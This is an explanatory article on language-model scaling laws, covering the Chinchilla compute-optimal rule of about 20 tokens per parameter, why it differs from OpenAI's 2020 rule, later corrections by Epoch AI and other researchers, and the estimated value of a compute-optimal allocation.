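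### Deriving the split from the formula

The best division of a budget follows from the formula in three steps:

1. Since C = 6ND, a model with N parameters can train on D = C/(6N) tokens. Putting this into the formula leaves N as the only unknown: L = E + A/N^α + B × (6N/C)^β.
2. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to N is zero. Taking the derivative and multiplying it by N gives αA/N^α = βB/D^β.
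3. Replacing D with C/(6N) again and solving for N gives N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)). The tokens are then D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)).

The second step is the same balance that Rosenfeld and colleagues described in 2019. The irreducible loss E drops out because it is the same however the budget is divided. A and B affect only G, which scales the best model's size by the same factor at every budget. How fast the model should grow with the budget depends only on α and β. DeepMind's fitted β is a little smaller than its α, so tokens should grow slightly faster than parameters.

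For the 5.76 × 10^23 operations that DeepMind counted as Gopher's budget, the formula gives a model of 40 billion parameters and about 2.4 trillion tokens. These figures come from the unrounded constants, which Epoch AI found in comments in the paper's source file. The rounded constants printed above give only 32 billion parameters. The first method gave 67 billion. Epoch AI later traced most of the gap between 40 and 67 billion to a fault in DeepMind's fitting procedure. The constants Epoch AI corrected give about 72 billion.

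The formula also shows that Gopher was trained on too little data for its size. With DeepMind's unrounded constants, Gopher's limited size adds 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds 0.22. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would have lowered the loss by only 0.05. For Chinchilla, the two terms are 0.09 and 0.14, so its smaller size raises the loss by 0.04 relative to Gopher, while its additional data lowers it by 0.08.

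### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. It chose 70 billion for Chinchilla, partly because a smaller model would have needed even more text. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, against Gopher's 300 billion. That already meant using the collection's largest source of web pages 1.24 times and Wikipedia 3.4 times. Chinchilla had 80 layers, as Gopher did, but each was half as wide.

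| Test | What it asks for | Chinchilla (70 billion) | Gopher (280 billion) | GPT-3 (175 billion) | Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% | 43.9% | not given |
| BIG-bench | 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% | not given | not given |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% | not comparable | not comparable |
| Natural Questions | Factual answers from memory, after 64 examples | 35.5% | 28.2% | 29.9% | not given |
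| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 83.7% | 79.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| HellaSwag | Plausible ending to a description | 80.8% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 80.2% |

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Forecasters had predicted that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. On BIG-bench, it did worse than Gopher on only four of the 62 tasks. The gains were smallest on tests such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the two models tied at 81.8%.

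Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include some of the test material. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged this problem for tests of text prediction and therefore put more weight on MMLU, BIG-bench and the question-answering tests. The improvement on those tests is large and broad enough that leaked answers probably don't explain most of it.

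However, the comparison didn't test the budget rule alone, because DeepMind also changed the optimizer, kept a more precise copy of the parameters during training, and slightly altered the tokenizer and the mix of text. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimizer and the more precise copy clearly improved the result at the same size. By the 6ND formula, Chinchilla also used 17% more compute than Gopher, although DeepMind described the budgets as equal. The extra compute would account for only a small part of the predicted improvement in loss. The paper does not report how much of Chinchilla's lead on the benchmarks came from the other changes.

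DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at large scale. Chinchilla's success is therefore good evidence that 280 billion parameters was too many for the budget, but not that 70 billion was better than 50 or 100 billion. That claim depends on extrapolating from the smaller runs, and Gopher's budget was about 190 times the largest budget in the second method.

Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher, so it also needed roughly a quarter of the memory and arithmetic to produce each token. DeepMind published the method and results but kept the model for its own researchers. The peer-reviewed version, *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference.

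### About 20 tokens per parameter

If parameters and tokens grow equally fast, the number of tokens per parameter stays the same at every compute budget. DeepMind's first method gives a little over 20, and developers now remember the result as a rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

With D = 20N, the compute formula becomes C = 120N², so the best model size N is the square root of C/120. For GPT-3's compute, this gives about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, whereas OpenAI had used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. According to DeepMind's first method, a model of GPT-3's size would be the right choice only with about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

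The three methods agree less well in absolute numbers than their exponents suggest:

| Parameters | Tokens, first method | Tokens, second method | Tokens, third method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 27 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |

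Only the first two methods support the familiar ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. In the third, the ratio rises from 27 to 94 as the model grows a thousandfold, but Epoch AI's corrected constants give a ratio of about 20 at Chinchilla's scale.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the parameter counts DeepMind listed for its models differ from those given by a standard calculation from the models' dimensions, by 7.4% on average and up to 15.2%. They refitted the formula with the listed counts and two alternatives. Each time, the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only about 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

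This is reassuring about the analysis, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not recheck the measurements, because they used the losses that Epoch AI had recovered from one of DeepMind's graphs. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) provides more independent evidence. Its experiments used a different dataset, the Pile, and also showed that about 20 tokens per parameter was nearly the best ratio.

The exact ratio of tokens to parameters matters less than its fame suggests, because the loss curves in DeepMind's second method are nearly flat around their minimums. *Cerebras-GPT* fits a curve to them and estimates that training at 10 or 40 tokens per parameter raises the loss by only about 0.3%, while training at one token per parameter, as Gopher's developers did, raises it by about 5%. Because a language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, making up that 5% takes a lot of extra compute.

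The rule also has limits that come from how DeepMind measured it:

- It assumes fresh text. DeepMind's scaling runs never completed a full pass through the collection, so they can't show what to do when text runs out.
- It may change with the quality of the text. Epoch AI points to a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, who found that a lower ratio was best for higher-quality data.
- It may not hold for much larger budgets. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted separate lines to their small, medium and large runs, the slopes differed. They suggested that even smaller models might be best for very large budgets.

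The rule's most important practical limit is that it minimises loss for a given amount of training compute and ignores the cost of using the model afterwards. A company that expects many users can save money by training a smaller model for longer, even though a larger model would have reached a lower loss with the same compute. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. Under the rule, the same compute would have gone to a model of nearly 80 billion parameters. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) notes that Meta trained even the 70-billion-parameter version on more than ten times the recommended amount of text.

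These models don't contradict DeepMind's result, because their developers had a different objective. But they show that the rule is a poor guide to what a sensible developer will build. It is more useful as a baseline for calculating how much training efficiency a developer gives up for a smaller model.

### Three allocation rules compared

Baidu's 2017 results imply a third rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The size of its best-fitting word models, N, grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the amount of data, D. If compute, C, is proportional to N × D, it grows as D^1.7. Data then grows as C^(1/1.7), or about C^0.59, and model size as about C^0.41.

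| Source | Model size grows as | Tokens grow as | With 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, 2017 (implied) | C^0.41 | C^0.59 | Model 6.7 times as large, 15 times the tokens |
| DeepMind, 2022 | about C^0.50 | about C^0.50 | Model 10 times as large, 10 times the tokens |
| OpenAI, 2020 | C^0.73 | C^0.27 | Model 29 times as large, 3.5 times the tokens |

Baidu's implied exponent is much closer to DeepMind's than OpenAI's is, and it is off in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. This is only suggestive evidence that Baidu had the better answer five years earlier, because Hestness and colleagues compared models trained on the same data, not with the same compute.

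Baidu measured the best model size for a fixed amount of data. DeepMind's formula has no such size, because in it a larger model always does better on the same data. Baidu found one because its larger models overfitted after many passes through the same text. The repeated passes also make the conversion to compute less reliable, since it works only if the number of passes stays about the same as models and data sets grow. The companion paper by Ardalani and colleagues gives reason to doubt that it does.

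The answer also depends on which of Baidu's networks one chooses. The same arithmetic gives 0.36 for the image networks, 0.44 for the four-layer word models, and 0.48 for the character models trained with Adam. The last nearly matches DeepMind's exponent, but a reader in 2017 would have found no reason in Baidu's paper to prefer it.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues noted their disagreement with Baidu in one sentence and did not try to explain it. They wrote that Baidu had found "super-linear scaling of dataset size with model size" (data growing faster than the model), whereas their own scaling was sub-linear. That sentence concerns their rule for avoiding overfitting. Their rule for dividing a compute budget differed even more from Baidu's result, since data grew only as about N^0.37. DeepMind's rule, under which data and model size grow in equal proportion, is on the boundary between super-linear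 and sub-linear scaling.

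## Why did OpenAI and DeepMind reach different answers?

OpenAI concluded that the best model size grows as the 0.73 power of compute, while DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.50. OpenAI's figure was too high mainly because it left out much of the compute its small models used and trained them with settings that suited larger ones. Two groups of researchers worked this out in 2024, and their results contradict DeepMind's earlier explanation.

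### DeepMind's explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule. OpenAI had estimated the results of short training runs from losses measured partway through much longer ones. The learning rate was still high at those points, so the losses were higher than they would have been in short runs with schedules matched to their length.

This could have distorted the budget rule if it affected small budgets most. When short runs look worse than they should, the best choice for a small budget appears to be a smaller model trained on more tokens. The distortion fades as budgets grow and runs lengthen, so the best model size seems to rise quickly with compute while the best number of tokens rises slowly.

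DeepMind showed that a learning-rate schedule badly matched to the length of training raises the loss. But Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that DeepMind did not show that the schedule changes the best way to divide a compute budget between model size and training data.

### The parameters OpenAI left out

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces most of the disagreement to how OpenAI counted parameters. OpenAI excluded the embeddings, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. Looking up a token in this table takes almost no computation, but a language model's final layer, which scores every possible next token, takes a lot. OpenAI's models apparently used the same table for both jobs, and OpenAI left the final layer out of its compute count as well.

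The omission matters most for small models, because the embeddings grow more slowly than the rest of the network. Pearce and Song fitted a formula to the sizes of DeepMind's models:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

Here N is the number of parameters outside the embeddings. A model with 1 million such parameters has another 4.7 million in its embeddings, while a model with 1 billion has only 47 million in its embeddings.

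Pearce and Song put this formula into DeepMind's loss law and worked out which models would look best to a researcher who left the embeddings out of the count. The table shows what their equations give for four model sizes, using Epoch AI's corrected constants for the loss law.

| Parameters without embeddings | All parameters | Best number of tokens, full count | Apparent best number, embeddings ignored |
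|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 0.17 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 10 million | 20 million | 0.56 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 100 million | 122 million | 3.1 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 24 billion | 26 billion |

When the parameter count includes embeddings, model size grows about 180 times from the top row to the bottom and the number of tokens about 140 times, so model size grows as C^0.51. When the count excludes embeddings, model size grows 1,000 times but the number of tokens only 17 times, so model size grows as C^0.71. This is close to OpenAI's rule, even though the calculation uses DeepMind's loss law.

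The smallest model causes most of the error. A researcher who counts only 1 million of its 5.7 million parameters will estimate the compute per token at less than a fifth of the true amount. Training a tiny model for a long time then appears to take little compute, so the estimated optimal number of tokens is too high at small compute budgets. The two counts are nearly equal at a billion parameters.

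Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range of sizes and got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. They call these exponents "local" because the relation isn't a true power law when the embeddings are left out. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters, on a collection of books, and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

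Pearce and Song's analysis also explains much of a second apparent disagreement, over how fast the loss falls with compute. Before correcting for batch size, OpenAI reported an exponent of -0.057, whereas DeepMind's formula implies -0.155, or -0.178 with the corrected constants. But DeepMind's exponents describe only the reducible loss, while OpenAI's describes the total loss. When Pearce and Song fitted OpenAI's kind of curve to losses simulated from DeepMind's law, they got exponents of -0.066 to -0.069. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) also reports that a plain power law fitted to DeepMind's data has an exponent of about -0.05.

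### Correcting OpenAI's method one step at a time

Porian and colleagues repeated OpenAI's experiment and then changed it in stages. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in more than 900 runs. They used two collections of web text, OpenWebText2 and RefinedWeb. OpenWebText2 resembles the text OpenAI used, and RefinedWeb resembles about half of the text DeepMind used.

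The first version of the replication copied OpenAI's batch size, learning-rate schedule and way of counting parameters. It gave exponents near 0.88, matching OpenAI's figure before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

| Version of the experiment | Exponent for model size, RefinedWeb | Exponent for model size, OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of OpenAI's method | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Final layer's compute included | 0.706 | 0.699 |
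| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run as well | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Batch size and optimizer settings chosen for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

Counting the final layer made the largest difference on both collections. Without it, the smallest model appears to have 0.3 million parameters instead of 5.2 million, and the largest 826 million instead of 902 million.

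The second correction concerns warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI warmed up models of every size for 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At small budgets, the best run was often no longer than the warm-up. Small models therefore needed extra tokens to get through it, which again inflated the optimal number of tokens at those budgets. Porian and colleagues instead warmed up each model over as many tokens as it had parameters.

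OpenAI had also used batches of about 524,000 tokens for every model, so a small model with a small budget got only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues tested many combinations of settings on small models to find better ones, then used the trends in those results to choose settings for the larger models. They gave the smallest model a batch about a thirteenth as large and a learning rate more than four times as high. They also had to make the optimizer average over more past updates when batches were small.

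After these corrections, the method predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute budget within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

OpenAI had already adjusted for batch size, so the table doesn't directly break down the gap between its published exponent of 0.73 and DeepMind's 0.50. Porian and colleagues also ran a test that kept their tuned settings but went back to OpenAI's parameter count and long warm-up, and got an exponent of 0.717. The gap therefore seems to come mostly from the long warm-up and from leaving the final layer out of the parameter count.

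### Why learning-rate decay mattered so little

Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the version that reproduced DeepMind's result used no decay.

OpenAI's learning-rate schedule was so long that it hardly affected the comparison. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, the best run never used more than 10 billion tokens. Over the first 10 billion tokens of a 131-billion-token schedule, the rate falls by less than 1.5%. The runs that determined the exponent therefore all had nearly constant learning rates after warm-up, and none gained much from decay.

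Pearce and Song found the same in their tiny models. Tuned constant learning rates and separate schedules for runs of different lengths both gave an exponent of 0.49. A single schedule for each model, as OpenAI had used, gave 0.46. On this evidence, DeepMind's proposed correction would have slightly raised OpenAI's exponent rather than lowering it.

DeepMind's explanation is partly right if "schedule" includes the warm-up. Porian and colleagues considered that reading but thought DeepMind meant decay, because its supporting experiment varied the decay and kept the warm-up fixed. DeepMind was also right that decay produces better models. In the new experiments, decay lowered the loss substantially and still helped at larger scales, but it barely changed the best division of the budget.

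The two 2024 papers disagree about how much the parameter count explains. It accounts for the whole gap in Pearce and Song's simulation, but for less than half of the fall from the uncorrected exponent in Porian and colleagues' runs. Porian and colleagues have stronger evidence, because they changed one part of the method at a time and used about as much compute as OpenAI had. Pearce and Song's experiments used roughly a thousandth of that. However, OpenAI also trained far smaller models than Porian and colleagues did, and the uncounted parameters matter most in small models.

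Differences in the training text probably explain little. In 2024, Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek reported an exponent of 0.578 for OpenWebText2 and attributed it to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got 0.518 on the same collection. They suspect DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the text, since the collection is small.

According to Porian and colleagues, OpenAI's October 2020 paper on images, video and mathematics also used the incomplete count and the long warm-up. That probably helps explain why its exponents also came out near 0.7.

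### Was it a bug, or a deception?

In the summer of 2026, an article about this history spread on Chinese social media. According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026), an essay written in reply, the article claimed that a bug in OpenAI's paper had misdirected the industry for two years and wasted a trillion dollars of compute. Retellings claimed that OpenAI had deceived the industry deliberately.

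The word "bug" came from Diogo Almeida, who had worked on language-model optimization at OpenAI. According to the essay, he admitted in a blog post that he had missed the problem himself and asked for a corrective note on the 2020 paper, which is not an accusation of fraud.

The essay doesn't specify which fault Almeida meant. "Bug" fairly describes the uncounted final layer, since OpenAI used a compute formula that was badly wrong for small models. It fits the warm-up and batch size less well, because those were poor experimental choices, and OpenAI had noticed the batch-size problem and tried to correct for it. Blaming everything on one bug would conflict with Porian and colleagues' results, and blaming learning-rate decay would conflict with both replications.

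Little evidence supports the claim that OpenAI deliberately misled its rivals. Kaplan and colleagues stated that they had left embeddings out of their parameter counts, and they described their warm-up and batch size. Pearce and Song relied only on information in the OpenAI and DeepMind papers for their main analysis. OpenAI also followed its own advice when it trained GPT-3, its most expensive model at the time, with far too many parameters for the compute budget. It would have had little reason to do so if the advice had been meant to mislead.

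The viral article also claimed that a French model reached a given level of grammatical ability 50 to 100 times more efficiently than an English one. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* traces this claim to a reader's comment under a blog post and cites a 2022 study that found French less efficient to train on than English.

OpenAI's paper contained signs that its budget rule might be wrong. One of its graphs showed that at many budgets the best run ended before the warm-up did or soon after. Its combined law for model size and data also implied an exponent of about 0.57. A careful reader in 2020 had reason to doubt the rule, although finding the cause would have taken new experiments or a detailed analysis. The essay's claim that any team running the study under the conditions of 2020 would have drawn the same biased curve is therefore too generous to OpenAI.

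### The mistake in DeepMind's third method

DeepMind's paper also had a mistake. Its third method, which fitted one formula to all the results, implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model trained with Chinchilla's compute, but DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, in line with its other two methods. Tamay Besiroglu and three colleagues at Epoch AI investigated in 2024. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 245 results from a graph in the paper by measuring each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. They then refitted the formula to 240 of them, leaving out five runs with very little text for their model size.

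| Constant | DeepMind's estimate | Epoch AI's estimate | Standard error of Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α (exponent for parameters) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (exponent for tokens) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Growth of best model size | C^0.46 | C^0.51 | 0.02 in the exponent |

The changes in β and E mostly offset the large change in B. At 100 billion tokens, the irreducible loss and the data penalty add up to 2.00 with DeepMind's constants and 2.01 with Epoch AI's. But the data penalty falls faster with more data under Epoch AI's corrected formula, so the two formulas give very different optimal amounts of text for a large model.

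The fault was in the program that searched for the best constants. DeepMind had averaged the errors over all the training runs instead of adding them up. This made the result hundreds of times smaller, so the program treated further improvements as negligible and stopped early. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, confirmed this.

The same fault made DeepMind's confidence interval for the model-size exponent far too narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Epoch AI calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Rounding added further error for anyone who used the printed formula, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

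With the fit corrected, all three of DeepMind's methods agree, so finding the mistake strengthened DeepMind's main conclusion.

### How robust is the corrected law?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether errors in counting parameters could have misled DeepMind, as they had OpenAI. They distorted DeepMind's parameter counts in several ways and refitted the formula each time. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best number of tokens per parameter but left it roughly constant across compute budgets. Adding or subtracting a fixed number changed the results more, because it changes a small model's count by a much larger percentage than a large model's.

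Shifting every parameter count by up to 40 million in either direction moved the fitted α between 0.20 and 0.48. With β near 0.37, the exponent for model size would range from about 0.65 down to 0.43. Subtracting a fixed number has much the same effect as OpenAI's omission of the embeddings and moves the exponent in the same direction. DeepMind was less exposed to this kind of error because its models were larger, the smallest having about 42 million parameters.

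DeepMind's second method takes the lowest point of a fitted parabola as the best model size for a budget. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can give the wrong answer even with perfect measurements. A parabola is symmetrical, but the true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off.

The error is small under ideal conditions. For DeepMind's published formula, it is 0.3% if the models range from half to twice the best size, and 4.1% if they range from a sixteenth to 16 times that size. The percentage is the same at every compute budget, so the error changes the recommended amounts but not the exponent.

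In real experiments, the range of sizes tested is often not centred on the best one. Meta used the parabola method to plan Llama 3. When Czech and colleagues refitted Meta's published results, the parabola method gave a token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula. They estimated that this would waste only 6.5% of the compute, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. For DeepMind's data, extended to Chinchilla's compute budget, they estimated that 37.9% would be wasted, and filtering out unsuitable measurements reduced the estimate to 12.5%. These percentages assume that the direct fit is right, so they are better evidence that the two methods disagree than of how much compute anyone wasted.

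Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the formula directly, as DeepMind's third method does. DeepMind applied that method incorrectly, but it may be the best of the three when the search program is reliable.

The formula may also need changing. DeepMind's version adds separate penalties for model size and data, so neither penalty affects the other. OpenAI's 2020 formula linked them by raising their sum to a power. *Skaling* (2026) combines such a link with exponents like DeepMind's. In one test, the combined formula's errors in predicting larger models were about a third of those from DeepMind's formula (0.47 against 1.48), though the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. OpenAI may therefore have been right that model size and data interact, even though its budget rule was wrong.

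Lilian Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, a June 2026 review, presents scaling laws as an empirical finding, and the fitted numbers depend heavily on how researchers obtain them. Li and colleagues warn that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* cites a finding that the exponent for model size can range from 0.46 to 0.80, depending on such choices.

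The evidence that parameters and training tokens should grow at roughly equal rates is much stronger than the evidence for any exact ratio between them at very large scale. For training budgets of 10^26 operations or more, over 170 times Chinchilla's, Epoch AI's corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

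## How much would a secret compute-optimal law have been worth?

Suppose one laboratory had known DeepMind's rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter while every other laboratory followed OpenAI's 2020 advice. DeepMind's formula, with its constants corrected, implies that this laboratory could have matched GPT-3 with about 60% of the compute OpenAI used, and Gopher with about half. That saving is equivalent to between six months and a year of ordinary progress in training methods. The advantage grows with the size of the training run, so the secret would have had modest value in 2020 and much more by 2023.

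The usual measure of such an advantage is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to increase to get the same result without the improvement. If the gain is 2, a laboratory using the old method needs twice as much compute.

### Matching GPT-3 and Gopher

For GPT-3, with the constants that Epoch AI corrected, the calculation goes like this:

1. Put GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens into the formula. The irreducible loss is 1.817, the penalty for limited size is 0.059 and the penalty for limited data is 0.132, so the predicted loss is 2.009.
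2. Find the model trained on 20 tokens per parameter whose two penalties also add up to 0.191. It has 40 billion parameters and trains on 800 billion tokens, with penalties of 0.099 and 0.092.
3. Work out its compute: 6 × 40 billion × 800 billion, or 1.92 × 10^23 operations.
4. Divide GPT-3's compute, 3.15 × 10^23, by that figure. The gain is 1.6.

The table repeats the calculation for Gopher and for the rounded constants that DeepMind printed in 2022.

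| | GPT-3, original constants | GPT-3, corrected | Gopher, original constants | Gopher, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for limited size | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.251 | 0.132 | 0.251 | 0.132 |
| Predicted loss | 2.002 | 2.009 | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Parameters of the equal model | 32 billion | 40 billion | 35 billion | 46 billion |
| Its tokens | 640 billion | 800 billion | 700 billion | 910 billion |
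| Its compute | 1.2 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 2.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 2.0 |

The corrected gains are more believable because they rest on the better fit. Part of the difference comes from rounding, since DeepMind's unrounded constants give gains of 2.2 for GPT-3 and 2.9 for Gopher. Twenty tokens per parameter is also close to the best ratio under the corrected formula, whereas the original formula favours a still smaller model. If the laboratory with the secret had followed the original printed formula exactly, it would have matched GPT-3 with 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens, for a gain of 3.0.

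A laboratory that secretly knew the law might have spent GPT-3's whole compute budget on a better model with about 51 billion parameters. A rival scaling up GPT-3 according to the 2020 exponents would have needed 1.8 times GPT-3's compute to match that model, calculated with the corrected constants, or 3.8 times with the original ones.

These multiples correspond to tiny differences in loss. With the corrected constants, the better division of GPT-3's budget lowers the predicted loss from 2.009 to 1.992, less than 1%. The gain in compute looks large because even that small a reduction takes a lot of compute. For the same reason, a small error in the fitted formula changes the gain considerably, and GPT-3's budget is about a hundred times the largest one in DeepMind's fixed-compute experiments. The gain for GPT-3 could easily be a factor of 1.4 or 2.

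A secret compute-optimal law would not have been worth much money at GPT-3's scale. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, so a 1.6- to 2.6-fold efficiency gain would have saved $5 million to $7 million.

### Why the advantage grows

The two rules have different exponents for model size (0.73 and 0.50), so if two developers start with the same model and follow different rules, the gap between their model sizes grows with every increase in compute.

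Scaling GPT-3 to 100 times its compute with the 2020 exponents gives a model of 5 trillion parameters trained on a trillion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter. A budget of that size is realistic, since Forethought estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations, more than 60 times GPT-3's compute. The next table gives the gain at this budget and, for comparison, the gains over two large models that companies did train.

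| Model | Compute | Equal model, original constants | Gain | Equal model, corrected constants | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540 billion parameters, 780 billion tokens) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 84 billion | 3.0 | 110 billion | 1.7 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (530 billion, 270 billion) | 8.6 × 10^23 | 36 billion | 5.4 | 49 billion | 2.9 |
| GPT-3 scaled up 100 times by the 2020 exponents (5 trillion, 1 trillion) | 3.2 × 10^25 | 149 billion | 12 | 232 billion | 4.9 |

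Megatron-Turing NLG is the most striking of these. Microsoft and Nvidia used 2.7 times as much compute to train it as OpenAI used for GPT-3, yet the corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.995, hardly better than GPT-3's 2.009. A laboratory that secretly knew the compute-optimal law could have matched that loss with less compute than GPT-3 took.

The gain does not always rise with the budget. Google used three times as much compute for PaLM as Microsoft and Nvidia used for their model, but it also trained PaLM on nearly three times as much text, so it wasted a smaller share of its compute. The figures for the 100-fold budget assume that rivals would have followed the 2020 exponents down to a fifth of a token per parameter. Some would surely have rejected a 5-trillion-parameter model for engineering reasons alone, and choosing a smaller one would have accidentally brought them closer to the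 compute-optimal size.

### The saving after training

Each matching model in these tables is much smaller than the model it equals, so it also takes less compute to run. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 560 billion for Gopher and 140 billion for a model a quarter of its size, such as Chinchilla. The smaller model saves 420 billion operations per token, so after 1.2 trillion tokens the saving equals the compute used to train Gopher.

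Whether that matters depends on the number of users. Once a model has processed 1.2 trillion tokens, the saving in use is worth more than anything the rule could have saved in training. Reaching that total takes more than three years at a billion tokens a day, but four months at ten billion. The gain would have been large for a company selling access to a popular model, and small for a laboratory that kept its models for its own researchers, as DeepMind did with Chinchilla.

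A smaller model also needs less memory. GPT-3's weights take up eleven of the larger V100 chips, while those of the equivalent 40-billion-parameter model fit on three. At the 100-fold budget, the 2020 rule leads to a model 22 to 34 times as large as its equivalent under DeepMind's rule. A developer might train a 5-trillion-parameter dense model and then find that hardly anyone could afford to use it.

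### Published estimates

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the change of rule gave a compute gain of 1.75 times for models on the scale of GPT-2 and 4 times for models on the scale of PaLM. For each budget, they took the lowest loss that OpenAI's law predicts and found the compute at which DeepMind's law predicts the same loss. OpenAI and DeepMind fitted their laws to different text, so models with the same predicted loss under the two laws may not be equally good. The calculation above avoids that problem by using DeepMind's formula for both sides of the comparison. With the original constants, it gives a gain of 3.0 times for PaLM as Google built it.

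*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also compares both rules using DeepMind's formula with the rounded constants. It reports a 3.7-fold gain at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute it gives for a typical notable model of 2023. Its formulas for the two rules give the same model at about 6 × 10^18 operations, within the range OpenAI had tested. Above that the rules diverge, and for very large budgets the gain grows roughly as the square root of compute, so it about triples when compute increases tenfold.

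At GPT-3's budget, the same formula gives a gain of 11, more than four times the 2.6 found above with the same constants. The gain is larger because the formula compares against a model that follows the 2020 rule, rather than against GPT-3 itself. The paper's version of that rule, which it derives from one of OpenAI's graphs, prescribes about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens for GPT-3's compute, whereas OpenAI trained a smaller model on more tokens.

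| What the rivals do with GPT-3's compute | Gain, original constants | Gain, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Build GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Apply OpenAI's published constants (310 billion) | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| Apply the rule as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs it (510 billion) | 9.9 | 5.5 |

(These figures hold the better-informed laboratory to 20 tokens per parameter. The 11 comes from letting it follow the original formula exactly.)

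The counterfactual therefore depends largely on how closely the rivals would have followed the 2020 paper's formula. Most of GPT-3's successors seem to have copied GPT-3 itself more than the formula, so the top row is the best guide to the early 2020s. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has a similar caveat. It is unclear which recipe many developers used, so the paper's figure does not measure the new rule's effect.

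Both papers allow a rough comparison between the change of rule and other advances. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.2 from the Transformer, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46. Most of the individual changes tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding position, brought gains below 2. The paper attributes a total gain of 3,360 to the improvements it counts between 2012 and 2023. Because gains multiply, it compares them on a logarithmic scale, where the 3.7 from the change of rule makes up about 16% of the total.

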